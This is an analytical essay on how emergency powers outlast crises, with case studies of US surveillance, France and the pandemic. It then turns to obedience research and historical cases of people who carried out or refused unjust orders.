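*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study by the economic historian Robert Higgs of how the American government grew in the twentieth century, is the best-known account of the ratchet effect. Higgs argued that government expands suddenly in a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. He focused mainly on how much of the economy the government controls, which its budget doesn't fully measure. New York City's rent controls, for instance, date from the Second World War, according to Econlib's *Government Growth*.

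Higgs's theory requires a crisis to leave government permanently more powerful than it would have been without the crisis. Suppose a government's power scores 100 on some scale and would normally grow by 2 points a year. A crisis raises it to 150, and six years after the crisis began it is back down to 120. That is 20 points above its old level, but only 8 above the 112 it would have reached anyway. If the score then stays at 120 for four years, it will be no higher than ordinary growth would have made it, and the crisis will have had no permanent effect.

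Higgs gave two reasons why it would. Crises leave behind agencies, laws and court rulings that officials can use again, and people who have lived with a larger government come to think of it as normal. He also argued that governments try to hide what their measures cost. A government that drafts soldiers spends less than one that pays enough to attract volunteers, but the draftees bear the difference.

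Posner and Vermeule object that none of this explains why powers can rise but not fall. If voters and legislators know that temporary powers tend to become permanent, they should demand safeguards before agreeing to new ones. Posner and Vermeule think technology and population growth explain the long-term rise of executive power better than a series of emergencies does. They also point out that individual rights have expanded over the same period.

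Mark Tushnet, another legal scholar, replied to them in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies* (2004). One of his themes is that a crisis makes new policies politically possible, including bad ones. Posner and Vermeule agree in *Emergencies and political change*, but add that upheaval can also free a country from a system that no longer works. Tushnet's point supplies part of the missing mechanism. Passing and repealing a law both take a majority, and an attack creates a majority for passing one almost overnight. No similar majority for repeal forms when the danger fades, because people who feel safe think about other things.

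### American surveillance since 2001

The House passed the Patriot Act by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. To reassure doubters, Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later extended them briefly, then made 14 of the 16 permanent.

Section 215, one of the two that remained temporary, let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. A secret court accepted the government's argument that this covered the records of nearly every phone call in the United States, which showed who called whom, when and for how long. Congress renewed the provision several times while most Americans did not know how the government was using it.

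Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the program in June 2013. In January 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no terrorism investigation whose outcome the program had concretely changed. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorized the program. Section 215 expired a few weeks later, and Congress restored it the next day in the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection. Under the act, phone companies would keep the records, and the government would have to ask for those connected to a particular person or account.

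Even under this narrower power, the NSA collected more than 534 million call records in 2017, starting from 40 targets. It abandoned the program after technical problems, and Section 215 expired again in March 2020. The House and Senate could not agree on a renewal, and the power has not returned.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has lasted longer. Congress passed it in 2008 to give a legal basis to surveillance that President Bush had begun in secret after September 11. The law let the government collect the calls and e-mails of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the government gets that message, and the FBI can search the collection for Americans'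 messages without a warrant. In April 2024 an amendment to require warrants for those searches failed in the House in a 212–212 tie, and Congress renewed Section 702 for two years.

The next renewal of Section 702 failed. In April 2026 Republican holdouts and Democrats in the House rejected an 18-month extension without changes and a five-year extension with some changes, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026). Short extensions kept the law in force until June. Trump then tried to tie its renewal to a voting bill that he could not get through Congress, Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) reports. He also chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems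 Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block an extension, CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports, and Section 702 lapsed on June 12.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that, according to the government, Section 702 contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. Congress still let it lapse just as the country was hosting the World Cup, which suggests that legislators do not always give way on security. But the lapse was not simply a victory for privacy, because the disputes behind it were partly about who would hold the power and what else Trump wanted in return.

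The surveillance also continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire. The latest dates from March 2026, so the agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027. After that, they will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on evidence that the person is an agent of a foreign power. Two Republican committee chairmen have urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorizing the surveillance without Congress.

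Members of both parties want to revive Section 702 before the new Congress meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that they hope to add it to the annual defense bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform it. In early December 2026 Congress had still not decided.

Over 25 years, Congress has made most of the Patriot Act's temporary powers permanent, narrowed one of the most intrusive before it expired, and let another formally lapse. The government also uses some powers less than it did. FBI searches for Americans' data under Section 702 fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Intelligence agencies can still learn far more about people than they could in 2000, but some of that growth would have happened without September 11, because people now carry phones that record where they go and whom they talk to. Posner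 and Vermeule make this point about technology, though nobody can say exactly how much of the growth technology explains.

### France after the 2015 attacks

On the night of November 13, 2015, Islamist gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night. It let police search homes without a judge's order, and let officials confine people to their homes and ban demonstrations. In the first three months, police carried out more than 3,000 searches, which led to only a few terrorism investigations.

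Officials soon used the powers against people who had nothing to do with terrorism. They put climate activists under house arrest during the Paris climate conference in December 2015. By May 2017, according to Amnesty International, they had banned 155 public gatherings and issued 639 orders to keep particular people away from protests, mostly protests against a labor law.

Parliament extended the emergency six times. The votes in the National Assembly show how Ackerman's rule might have worked.

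| Vote | For | Against | Share in favor | Share Ackerman would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 551 | 6 | 99% | Over 50% |
| February 2016 | 212 | 31 | 87% | 60% |
| May 2016 | 46 | 20 | 69.7% | 70% |
| July 2016 | 489 | 26 | 95% | 80% |
| December 2016 | 288 | 32 | 90% | 80% |
| July 2017 | 137 | 13 | 91% | 80% |

The May vote would have failed by a fraction of a percentage point, although the government would surely have found a few more of its deputies if it had needed them. On July 14, Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and a week later parliament extended the emergency by six months. Even an 80% rule would not have stopped that extension. Ackerman foresaw this weakness when he wrote that very large majorities can't last in a divided society unless terrorists keep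 striking.

The emergency ended on November 1, 2017, but only because parliament had just put modified versions of the main emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could still restrict a suspect's movements, but they had to let him move around at least his own town instead of confining him to his home. The police could still search homes to prevent terrorism, but a judge had to approve each search first. Officials also kept the power to close places of worship and set up security zones. These provisions were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them until July 2021 and then made them permanent.

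Of the three cases, this one fits the ratchet effect best. The powers shrank when the crisis ended, but not to their former size, and there was no obvious technological reason for the change. The judge's approval is a real safeguard, and a defender of the law could say that the threat had not gone away. If so, France changed its policy in response to a lasting danger rather than failing to notice that the danger had passed. But France had first tried the powers as temporary measures, and they were familiar by 2017.

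### The pandemic

Pandemic restrictions affected far more people and mostly disappeared. England ended its remaining domestic restrictions in February 2022, and most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired a month later, two years after Parliament passed it. The United States ended its national emergency in April 2023. Hardly any democracy still orders people to stay at home, limits private gatherings or closes churches.

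Courts helped in some places, usually after the worst was over. In May 2020 the U.S. Supreme Court refused by 5–4 to block California's limits on church services. In November it blocked New York's, also by 5–4. The crisis had not ended, but Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, so the change may reflect who was on the Court more than how afraid the justices were. In July 2021 Spain's Constitutional Court ruled that the strict lockdown of spring 2020 was unconstitutional because the government had declared the wrong kind of emergency. The ruling let people recover their fines, but the lockdown had ended more than a year earlier.

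Israel's Supreme Court acted sooner. In April 2020 it ruled that the domestic security service could not keep tracking infected people's phones unless parliament passed a law allowing it. Parliament passed one within three months. As in the American war cases, the judges insisted on proper procedure, and the legislature then approved the policy. The tracking ended in late 2021.

Some governments found a new reason to keep their powers. In May 2022, days before Hungary's pandemic emergency was due to end, parliament changed the constitution so that a war in a neighboring country could justify a state of emergency. Orbán's government declared a new one the same day, citing the war in Ukraine, and kept renewing it. In Singapore, officials had promised that data from a contact-tracing program would be used only for tracing, but admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain it for criminal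 investigations. After public anger, parliament limited police use of the data to serious crimes, and the government later shut the program down.

### Why some powers end

Expiry dates help, but less than their supporters hope. With an expiry date, a power lapses if legislators can't agree on whether to keep it. Section 702 would still be in force if its opponents had needed to pass a repeal, because neither party had the votes to overcome a veto. But an expiry date doesn't by itself lead people to oppose a power. When the Patriot Act's provisions first came up for renewal, few people outside the government knew how officials were using them, and Congress made most of them permanent.

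Emergency policies attract more opposition when they burden most people in ways they notice. During a lockdown, almost everyone loses something every day. Shop owners lose customers, children miss school, and a politician who promises to end the lockdown can expect votes. During France's state of emergency, most people never had their homes searched or were ordered not to leave town, so they had little personal reason to complain. The U.S. phone records program covered nearly everybody, but nobody could feel its effects, and it lasted until two years after Snowden made it public.

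Whether a power ends also depends on whether anybody wants to keep it. Police forces and intelligence agencies use surveillance every day and will lobby to keep it, whereas no government department needs people to stay at home once an epidemic is over. People can also see an epidemic end, as hospitals empty and deaths fall, and a war between countries usually ends with a surrender or a treaty. Terrorism has no clear end, as Ackerman points out, because nobody can be sure that there won't be another attack.

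Three cases can't show which of these things matters most, because lockdowns were all at once visible, burdensome to the majority, useless to the police and tied to a danger that faded. Airport security helps to separate these factors. Every passenger sees it and loses time to it, but the United States required nearly all passengers to take off their shoes from 2006 until July 2025, after a man tried to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb in 2001. Apparently people will put up with a visible, widely shared restriction for almost twenty years if it takes each of them only a minute.

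## Who carries out unjust orders and who refuses

A government that wants to detain thousands of people needs others to carry out its orders. The fifth step of the pessimistic argument is that enough people will do so. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and at least 170,000 informants, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Polls are a poor guide to whether people will carry out such orders, because a policeman can dislike a decree and still enforce it.

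How much a refusal matters depends on how easily the government can replace the person who refuses. Suppose an arrest needs a clerk, a judge, two policemen and a jailer, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. If nobody else could do their jobs, the arrest would go ahead only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If the government could find a willing substitute by the next morning, nearly every arrest would go ahead, though some would be delayed by a day. Scattered refusals therefore do little unless the people who refuse are hard to replace with other people or machines.

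### Milgram's experiment

The psychologist Stanley Milgram wanted to know how readily people obey unjust orders. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he argued that even if a single person thought of the Nazis' policies of mass murder, carrying them out required a very large number of obedient people.

Stanley Milgram recruited 40 men from the area around Yale University for what he said was a study of memory. Each man met a second volunteer, who was actually an accountant working for Milgram. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner", and the experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. The teacher read out word pairs and tested the learner on them. For each wrong answer, he had to press the next switch up on a fake shock generator. Its 30 switches were marked from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: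 Severe Shock" and, at the end, "XXX".

If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used four prods in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended. The teacher could keep his $4.50 whether he obeyed or refused.

None of the 40 men quit before 300 volts, when the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. Five refused to go further at that point, nine more quit over the next five switches, and 26 continued to 450 volts. Psychology students who had read a description of the experiment predicted that about 1% would go that far. Many of the men who obeyed sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their skin, and some called the experiment senseless while continuing to press the switches.

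### What made people stop

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment in 1961 and 1962, and the famous result comes from one of the versions in which more people obeyed. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, leaving out two in which obeying the experimenter meant stopping the shocks. In those 21 versions, 323 of 740 participants, or 43.6%, went to 450 volts.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
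|---|---|---|
| Participant reads the words, someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Learner pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner shouts from the next room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves the participant to continue alone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
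| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two other teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

When participants in Milgram's experiments could choose the shock level themselves, hardly anyone chose the highest, so a hidden wish to hurt people does not explain the results. But nearly everyone was willing to read out the words while someone else gave the shocks. This is the most worrying result for anyone who fears repression, because most people who work for a repressive government never touch a victim. They type lists, drive trucks and check papers.

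### Replications and the archives

Ethics committees would no longer allow Milgram's full experiment, so the psychologist Jerry Burger ran a partial replication, published in 2009, that ended at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In the version of the experiment he followed, 33 of Milgram's 40 participants continued past that point, and 26 of those 33 went to the end. In Burger's replication, 28 of 40 were ready to continue, and the difference between the two results is small enough to be due to chance. Burger had told his participants at least three times that they could leave and keep the money.

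*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports a shortened version of Milgram's obedience experiment, run in Poland. In it, 36 of 40 participants pressed the 150-volt switch. Among participants who had first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner, 31 of 40 did. The difference could be due to chance, but the experimenter had to urge the participants who had taught first more often.

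Milgram's archive at Yale has made his results harder to interpret. The experimenter often went beyond the four scripted prods, so some participants faced more pressure than the published account suggests. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recordings. Each shock was supposed to be part of a five-step sequence, from reading the question to reading out the correct answer. Participants who went to 450 volts broke the rules at least once in 48.4% of these sequences on average, for example by reading the next question while the learner was screaming. For participants who quit, the figure was 30.6% of the sequences before they stopped. The most obedient participants had often given up on the memory test and just kept delivering shocks.

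Many participants also doubted that the shocks were real. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, 56% said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24% thought he probably was. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) reports that in 91 interviews recorded just after the sessions, most obedient participants said they had continued because they thought the learner was not really being harmed.

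Milgram's participants had an obvious motive to say they trusted the experimenter. If they did trust him, the experiment shows less about cruelty than Milgram thought, but it is still relevant to repression. A policeman who arrests an innocent man may also trust that his superiors had a good reason for the order.

### Orders or a shared cause

Milgram thought that people who obey an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible. Alexander Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, reject this and argue that people help an authority do harm when they identify with its cause, which in Milgram's experiments was science. One participant told Milgram afterwards that he was happy to have "been of service".

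Their best evidence is that the fourth prod, the only one that is clearly an order, hardly ever worked. According to the reference entry *Obedience to Authority*, not one participant in Burger's main group continued after hearing it. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged several of Milgram's versions with actors and got almost the same result.

But participants heard the fourth prod only after resisting the other three, so only the most reluctant people heard it. An online experiment avoided this problem by giving each group a single prod during an unpleasant task. People who received the direct order still dropped out sooner than the others. The task harmed nobody, though, so the result is weak evidence about orders to hurt someone. Grzyb and Dolinski explain the fourth prod's failure in their own kind of experiment differently. Participants had been promised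 that they could leave at any time, and "you have no other choice" broke that promise.

In some recent studies, how strongly participants identified with the experimenter also did not predict whether they obeyed. In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms* (Le and Caspar, 2026), an experimenter ordered participants to give another person real, mildly painful shocks. Those who identified strongly with the experimenter refused about as often as those who did not.

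Embarrassment may explain some of the obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis that grouped the versions of Milgram's experiment by whether participants had to confront the experimenter to stop. On average, 55% continued to the final shock in versions that required a confrontation, compared with 11% in the others. Someone who dreads a confrontation can follow an order without believing in its purpose, so a government can use such people in addition to its true supporters.

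### The Stanford prison study

In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and randomly assigned male students to be guards or prisoners. Some of the guards humiliated the prisoners, woke them at night and made them clean toilets with their bare hands. Zimbardo ended the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks. He and his colleagues concluded that the guards' aggression was a natural consequence of wearing the uniform and having the power that came with it.

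Thibault Le Texier examined the study's recordings and papers for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, published in English in 2019. He found that the staff had given the guards rules and ideas for mistreating the prisoners. Some of these came from an earlier mock prison that a student had run in a dormitory. That student served as warden in the experiment and pressed a reluctant guard to be tougher for the sake of the study. Several guards thought they were there to help the researchers produce results, not as subjects themselves. Haslam and Reicher quote the briefing in which Zimbardo told the guards that they could create "a sense of fear to some degree" and leave the prisoners powerless.

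The Stanford prison experiment can't show that a uniform is enough to make people cruel. It may show that some students will mistreat others when a respected professor asks for their help, which is closer to Haslam and Reicher's theory than to Zimbardo's. Zimbardo replied that he had never told the guards to be as cruel as some of them were, and that others stayed decent under the same instructions. Both points are fair, but they weaken his claim that the role explained the cruelty.

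Haslam and Reicher ran a mock prison for the BBC in 2001 and did not coach the guards. The guards never became a united group, and the prisoners overthrew them and set up a more equal system. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, cites this as a counterexample to the Stanford prison experiment but leaves out that the equal system then began to fail and that some of the men planned a new hierarchy harsher than the first. The participants also knew they were on television, so neither stage is reliable evidence about real prisons.

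Lönnqvist argues that psychology favors gloomy results because they attract attention and make experts seem necessary. He counted about four times as many pages on topics such as conformity, prejudice and aggression as on helping and cooperation in three introductory textbooks. Readers who learn about human nature mainly from famous experiments may therefore expect too little of people.

### A police battalion in Poland

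In historical cases the victims are real, and everyone involved knows the danger is real too. The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is a study of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men, many of them middle-aged workers from Hamburg. On July 13, 1942, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów and shoot the women, children and old people. He was visibly upset and said any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out.

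One man stepped forward to be excused. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp cut the captain off, and ten or twelve others then stepped forward. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. Some men asked to be excused after the shooting had begun, and others hid or wandered off. Browning estimated that between 10% and 20% of those assigned to the firing squads got out of the shooting. Over the next 16 months, the battalion shot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 more on trains to the death camp at Treblinka.

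Trapp did not punish the men who stepped out. Browning notes that in hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant could document a case in which someone was severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. He thinks pressure from comrades mattered more than fear of superiors. A man who stepped out left the others to do his share of a horrible job and risked looking like a coward. Those who refused mostly said they were too weak to do it, not that it was wrong, so their refusal did not challenge the others.

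Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) but reached a different conclusion. He argued that German culture had long contained an "eliminationist" hatred of Jews, and that the men killed because they thought it was right. As evidence that they were not reluctant, he cited men who posed for photographs with their victims and a captain who brought his new wife along while his men cleared a ghetto.

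Both historians relied heavily on what the men told prosecutors in the 1960s, when they had good reason to lie. Goldhagen disregarded the men's claims of reluctance unless other evidence supported them. This is understandable, but it removes much of the evidence that could have proved him wrong. His theory also does not easily explain why Ukrainian, Latvian and Lithuanian auxiliaries took part in the killing, or why Germans let millions of Soviet prisoners of war die. Most historians found Browning more convincing, though many now give ideology more weight than he did in 1992.

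Both explanations can be true of the same battalion. Some men may have been eager, while others did not want to let their comrades down. By 1942 they had lived through nine years of dictatorship and propaganda, so their conduct is weaker evidence of how police in a democracy would behave in the first months of an emergency.

### Eichmann and the banality of evil

The philosopher Hannah Arendt attended the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organized the deportation of millions of Jews. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) she described him as a man who talked in clichés and seemed unable to see anything from another person's point of view, rather than as a monster or a fanatic. She called this "the banality of evil". Many readers took her to mean that he had simply followed orders, and Milgram's results seemed to confirm that reading.

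Eichmann had good reason to present himself in court as a dull bureaucrat. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, the philosopher Bettina Stangneth examined what he had said and written in Argentina before his capture. According to The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*, he was proud of his "creative" work and thought that exterminating the Jews would have fulfilled a duty. Haslam and Reicher add that he defied his superior, Heinrich Himmler, when he thought Himmler was not committed enough to the killing.

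Arendt was probably wrong about Eichmann, but she may still have been right about the thousands of people below him. A government may need fanatics to plan its crimes, but it may be able to carry out much of the work with people who are merely cooperative. A railway official, for example, could schedule deportation trains without having a strong opinion about Jews.

### People who hid Jews

Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has recognized more than 28,000 non-Jews who risked their lives to help Jews survive. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), the sociologists Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed about 400 rescuers and 126 people who had lived in the same countries but had not rescued anyone. Rescuers felt responsible for a wider range of people, and more often remembered parents who had explained rules to them instead of beating them. But the interviews took place about 40 years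 after the war, and people who had behaved well may have remembered their childhoods more warmly.

About two-thirds of the rescuers first helped because someone asked them to. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalyzed the interviews in 2000 and found that being asked was strongly linked to helping, even after accounting for differences in personality and circumstances. Part of this link must exist because people in danger asked those they expected to say yes. But the link also suggests that some people who did nothing might have helped if someone had asked them.

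### Whether the experiments disprove good character

Philosophers known as situationists think results like Milgram's undermine the ordinary idea of a good person. The best-known statement of this view is John Doris's *Lack of Character* (2002).

1. A person with a virtue such as compassion acts on it reliably, in many different situations.
2. If many people had such virtues, small changes in a situation would seldom change whether they behaved well.
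3. In experiments, small changes often do.
4. So few people have such virtues.

Doris does not deny that people have narrower traits, such as being kind to friends or honest about money. Besides Milgram's work, situationists often cite a 1973 experiment at Princeton in which seminary students passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry.

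Defenders of virtue dispute the third premise, arguing that the changes were not small. When two other teachers refuse to continue, they give a confused participant good evidence that continuing is wrong. Rachana Kamtekar argues that a virtue is part of how a person reasons about a whole situation, not a habit of always doing the same kind of thing. Milgram's participants may have felt real compassion but also thought they owed it to the experimenter to finish.

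They also object that the experiments cover only single situations. Milgram tested each person once, and nobody can judge a person's character from one strange hour. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal. A child's honesty in one test had a correlation of only about 0.23 with honesty in another. But averages are more consistent than single acts. If any two situations have a correlation of *r*, then the average over *k* situations and the average over another *k* similar ones have a correlation of

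*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With an average correlation between tests of *r* = 0.23 and *k* = 9 tests, the combined score has a reliability of about 0.73. People may therefore differ quite consistently in how honest they are over a month, even though one test of a child's honesty is a poor predictor of the next. This is good evidence that character exists, but it doesn't help much in predicting who will take part in repression. A conscript may face only one order to shoot, and his average conduct over the year is a poor guide to whether he will obey it.

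Finally, defenders point out that many people refused: 35% in Milgram's best-known version and 56% across the 21 versions that Haslam and colleagues combined. But these people would not necessarily always refuse. Obedience was 62.5% when the learner shouted from the next room and 10% when two other teachers refused first. If the groups were similar, at least half of the participants would have obeyed in the first case and refused in the second. No more than 7.5% would have refused in every version, because only 7.5% refused when they just had to read out the words, not give the shocks. A defender can reply that reading words is less serious than giving shocks, so a decent person might reasonably treat the two differently.

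The conclusion is consistent with Aristotle's view that full virtue is rare, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that officials' good character will protect a constitution. Shklar had already given up that hope, and wanted institutions that would work for people who are neither brave nor wise.

### What makes refusal likelier

Early dissent matters because each step makes the next one seem normal. In the version of Milgram's experiment that Burger followed, half of the 14 participants who refused had stopped by 150 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski note that the people who quit were most often those who had needed urging earlier. At Józefów, the chance to refuse came before the shooting started, and a dozen men took it only after another man had done so and Trapp had protected him.

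People are much more likely to refuse when they see **others refuse**, though one ally may not be enough. When two other teachers refused in Milgram's experiment, obedience fell to 10%. In Burger's, 30 participants watched a single teacher refuse at 90 volts, and 63% were still ready to continue past 150. Milgram's two teachers quit later, after the learner had begun to protest, which may have made their example more persuasive. In an easier test, Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of lines while a group of actors gave obviously wrong answers. Participants went along with the group only a quarter as often if one other person gave the right answer.

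**A lawful alternative** lets people refuse without a confrontation. Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann of Battalion 101 told his superiors before the massacre at Józefów that he would not take part in shooting defenseless women and children. They gave him another task, and he later got a transfer back to Hamburg. But many people will not refuse even when they can do so safely. Piero Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Paul van Lange (2012) asked 149 students in Amsterdam to write a statement urging their friends to join a cruel experiment, then left them alone with forms for reporting it to an ethics committee. About 77% wrote the statement, 14% refused and 9% reported the experiment. When the researchers described the situation to other students, only 4% said they would have written the statement.

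Giving people a way to avoid carrying out an unjust order can also help the authority that issued it. The men who left the firing squads at Józefów kept their consciences clearer, and Trapp replaced them with others.

**Doubt about the authority's legitimacy** has only limited laboratory support as a reason for refusing orders. When Milgram repeated his experiment in a shabby office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, with no visible connection to Yale, 19 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In a similar version at Yale, which textbooks often use as the comparison, 26 of 40 did so. Only 20 of 40 did when Milgram repeated that version at Yale with different actors, so the move to Bridgeport may have made no difference. In another version, 11 of 20 participants obeyed a fellow volunteer whom the experimenter had left in charge. Participants refused more often when authorities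 disagreed. When one experimenter said to stop and another said to continue, only 4 of 20 went on to 450 volts. Soldiers may also be more likely to refuse an order when a court or parliament openly declares it illegal, as the National Assembly did in Seoul.

Soldiers sometimes have to judge an order without that help. On October 29, 1956, the day Israel went to war with Egypt, the Israeli Border Police imposed an early curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border, with orders to shoot anyone outside. Many villagers were at work and did not know about the curfew. At Kafr Qasim the police killed nearly 50 of them as they came home. Officers in neighboring villages had the same orders, but most let returning villagers through. An Israeli court later convicted eight of the men responsible and ruled that soldiers must disobey an order so plainly illegal that a black flag seems to fly over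 it. All eight were free by early 1960, so later soldiers had a clear duty to refuse such orders but little reason to fear punishment for obeying them.

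## Populations that resisted, reversed or approved emergency rule

The sixth step of the pessimistic argument is that the public does not reverse the loss. The six cases in the table include both real and invented dangers. Some of the governments lost power, and one grew more popular.

| Case | Threat the government named | Powers it took | What the public did | What elites did | Position in December 2026 |
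|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1975–77 | "Internal disturbance" | Mass detention, censorship, a postponed election | Protested little, then voted the government out | Parliament and the Supreme Court gave way | Ended in 1977 |
| South Korea, 2024 | "Anti-state forces" | Martial law, a ban on politics | Thousands rushed to parliament | Lawmakers voted it down, some officers held back | Ended in six hours, president in custody |
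| Ukraine, 2025 | Russian influence in anti-corruption agencies | Control over those agencies | Protested in several cities | Parliament passed the law, then undid it | Law reversed in nine days |
| El Salvador, since 2022 | Gangs | Arrests without the usual rights | Re-elected the president | Legislators renewed the powers every month | Still in force |
| Hungary, 2020–26 | Covid-19, then war in Ukraine | Government by decree | Re-elected the government in 2022, removed it in 2026 | The ruling party kept renewing the powers | Ended in May 2026 |
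| United States, since 2025 | Crime and unrest | Troops in cities | Split by party, with very large protests | Some judges and governors resisted | Troops in Washington until 2029 |

### India's Emergency

In June 1975 a court in Allahabad found that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had broken election law in 1971 and barred her from elected office for six years. While she appealed, the opposition leader Jayaprakash Narayan told a rally in Delhi that soldiers and police should refuse illegal orders. Late that night India's president signed a proclamation of emergency at Gandhi's request. Police began arresting her opponents and officials cut the power to many of Delhi's newspapers before she told her cabinet the next morning.

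Over the next 21 months the authorities arrested or detained about 110,000 people under security laws. Officials with quotas pressed poor men into sterilization, and doctors performed about eight million operations in one year. In April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled 4–1 that detainees could not ask a judge to review their detention. Parliament twice postponed the election due in March 1976. Open resistance was limited, partly because most of its potential leaders were in prison.

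In January 1977, Gandhi unexpectedly called an election and released most of her opponents. Historians disagree about why, though she may have believed reports that she would win. Her Congress party fell from 352 seats to 154, she lost her own seat, and the Emergency ended the day after the results became clear.

The result varied by region. In Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, two northern states where the sterilization drive had been harsh, Congress won none of the 139 seats. In the four large southern states, where the drive had been milder, it won 92 of 129. Southerners had lived under the same censorship and detention laws, so many voters may have been punishing Congress more for what officials had done to them and their neighbors than for the loss of democratic principles. The opposition was also much stronger in the north, which explains some of the difference.

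The new parliament made another such emergency harder to declare. Since 1978 the government has needed to show war, external aggression or armed rebellion, and two-thirds of those voting in each chamber must approve within a month. Voters returned Gandhi to power in 1980, after the coalition that had beaten her fell apart, and she never declared another national emergency. Indians had been able to reverse emergency rule only because she held an election and accepted her defeat.

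### Six hours in Seoul

South Koreans could not wait for an election. The opposition majority had cut President Yoon Suk Yeol's budget and impeached several of his officials, and he accused it of sympathizing with North Korea.

| Time, December 3–4, 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| About 10:50 p.m. | Police start closing the National Assembly's gates. Lawmakers, including the 67-year-old speaker, climb the fence |
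| About 11:25 p.m. | The martial law command bans all political activity and takes control of the media |
| 11:48 p.m. | Helicopters begin landing special forces in the grounds |
| 12:34 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter. Staff pile up furniture and spray fire extinguishers at them |
| 1:01 a.m. | All 190 lawmakers present, 18 of them from Yoon's party, vote to end martial law |
| About 1:10 a.m. | Soldiers start to leave the building |
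| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law |

The constitution requires a president to end martial law when a majority of all 300 members demands it, so the lawmakers needed 151 votes. The crowd outside helped them get in and delayed soldiers and vehicles. Some officers did as little as they could. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to have the lawmakers dragged out, but his men did not do so. The Constitutional Court credited the citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

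Yoon's party was less willing to oppose him afterwards. Nearly all its members walked out of the first impeachment vote on December 7, which failed. The second passed a week later by 204 to 85, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025. The public was divided. In mid-January 2025 Gallup Korea found 57% in favor of removing him and 36% against, and a few days later his supporters stormed a Seoul courthouse. His party's candidate won 41% of the vote in the presidential election that June, against 49% for the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung.

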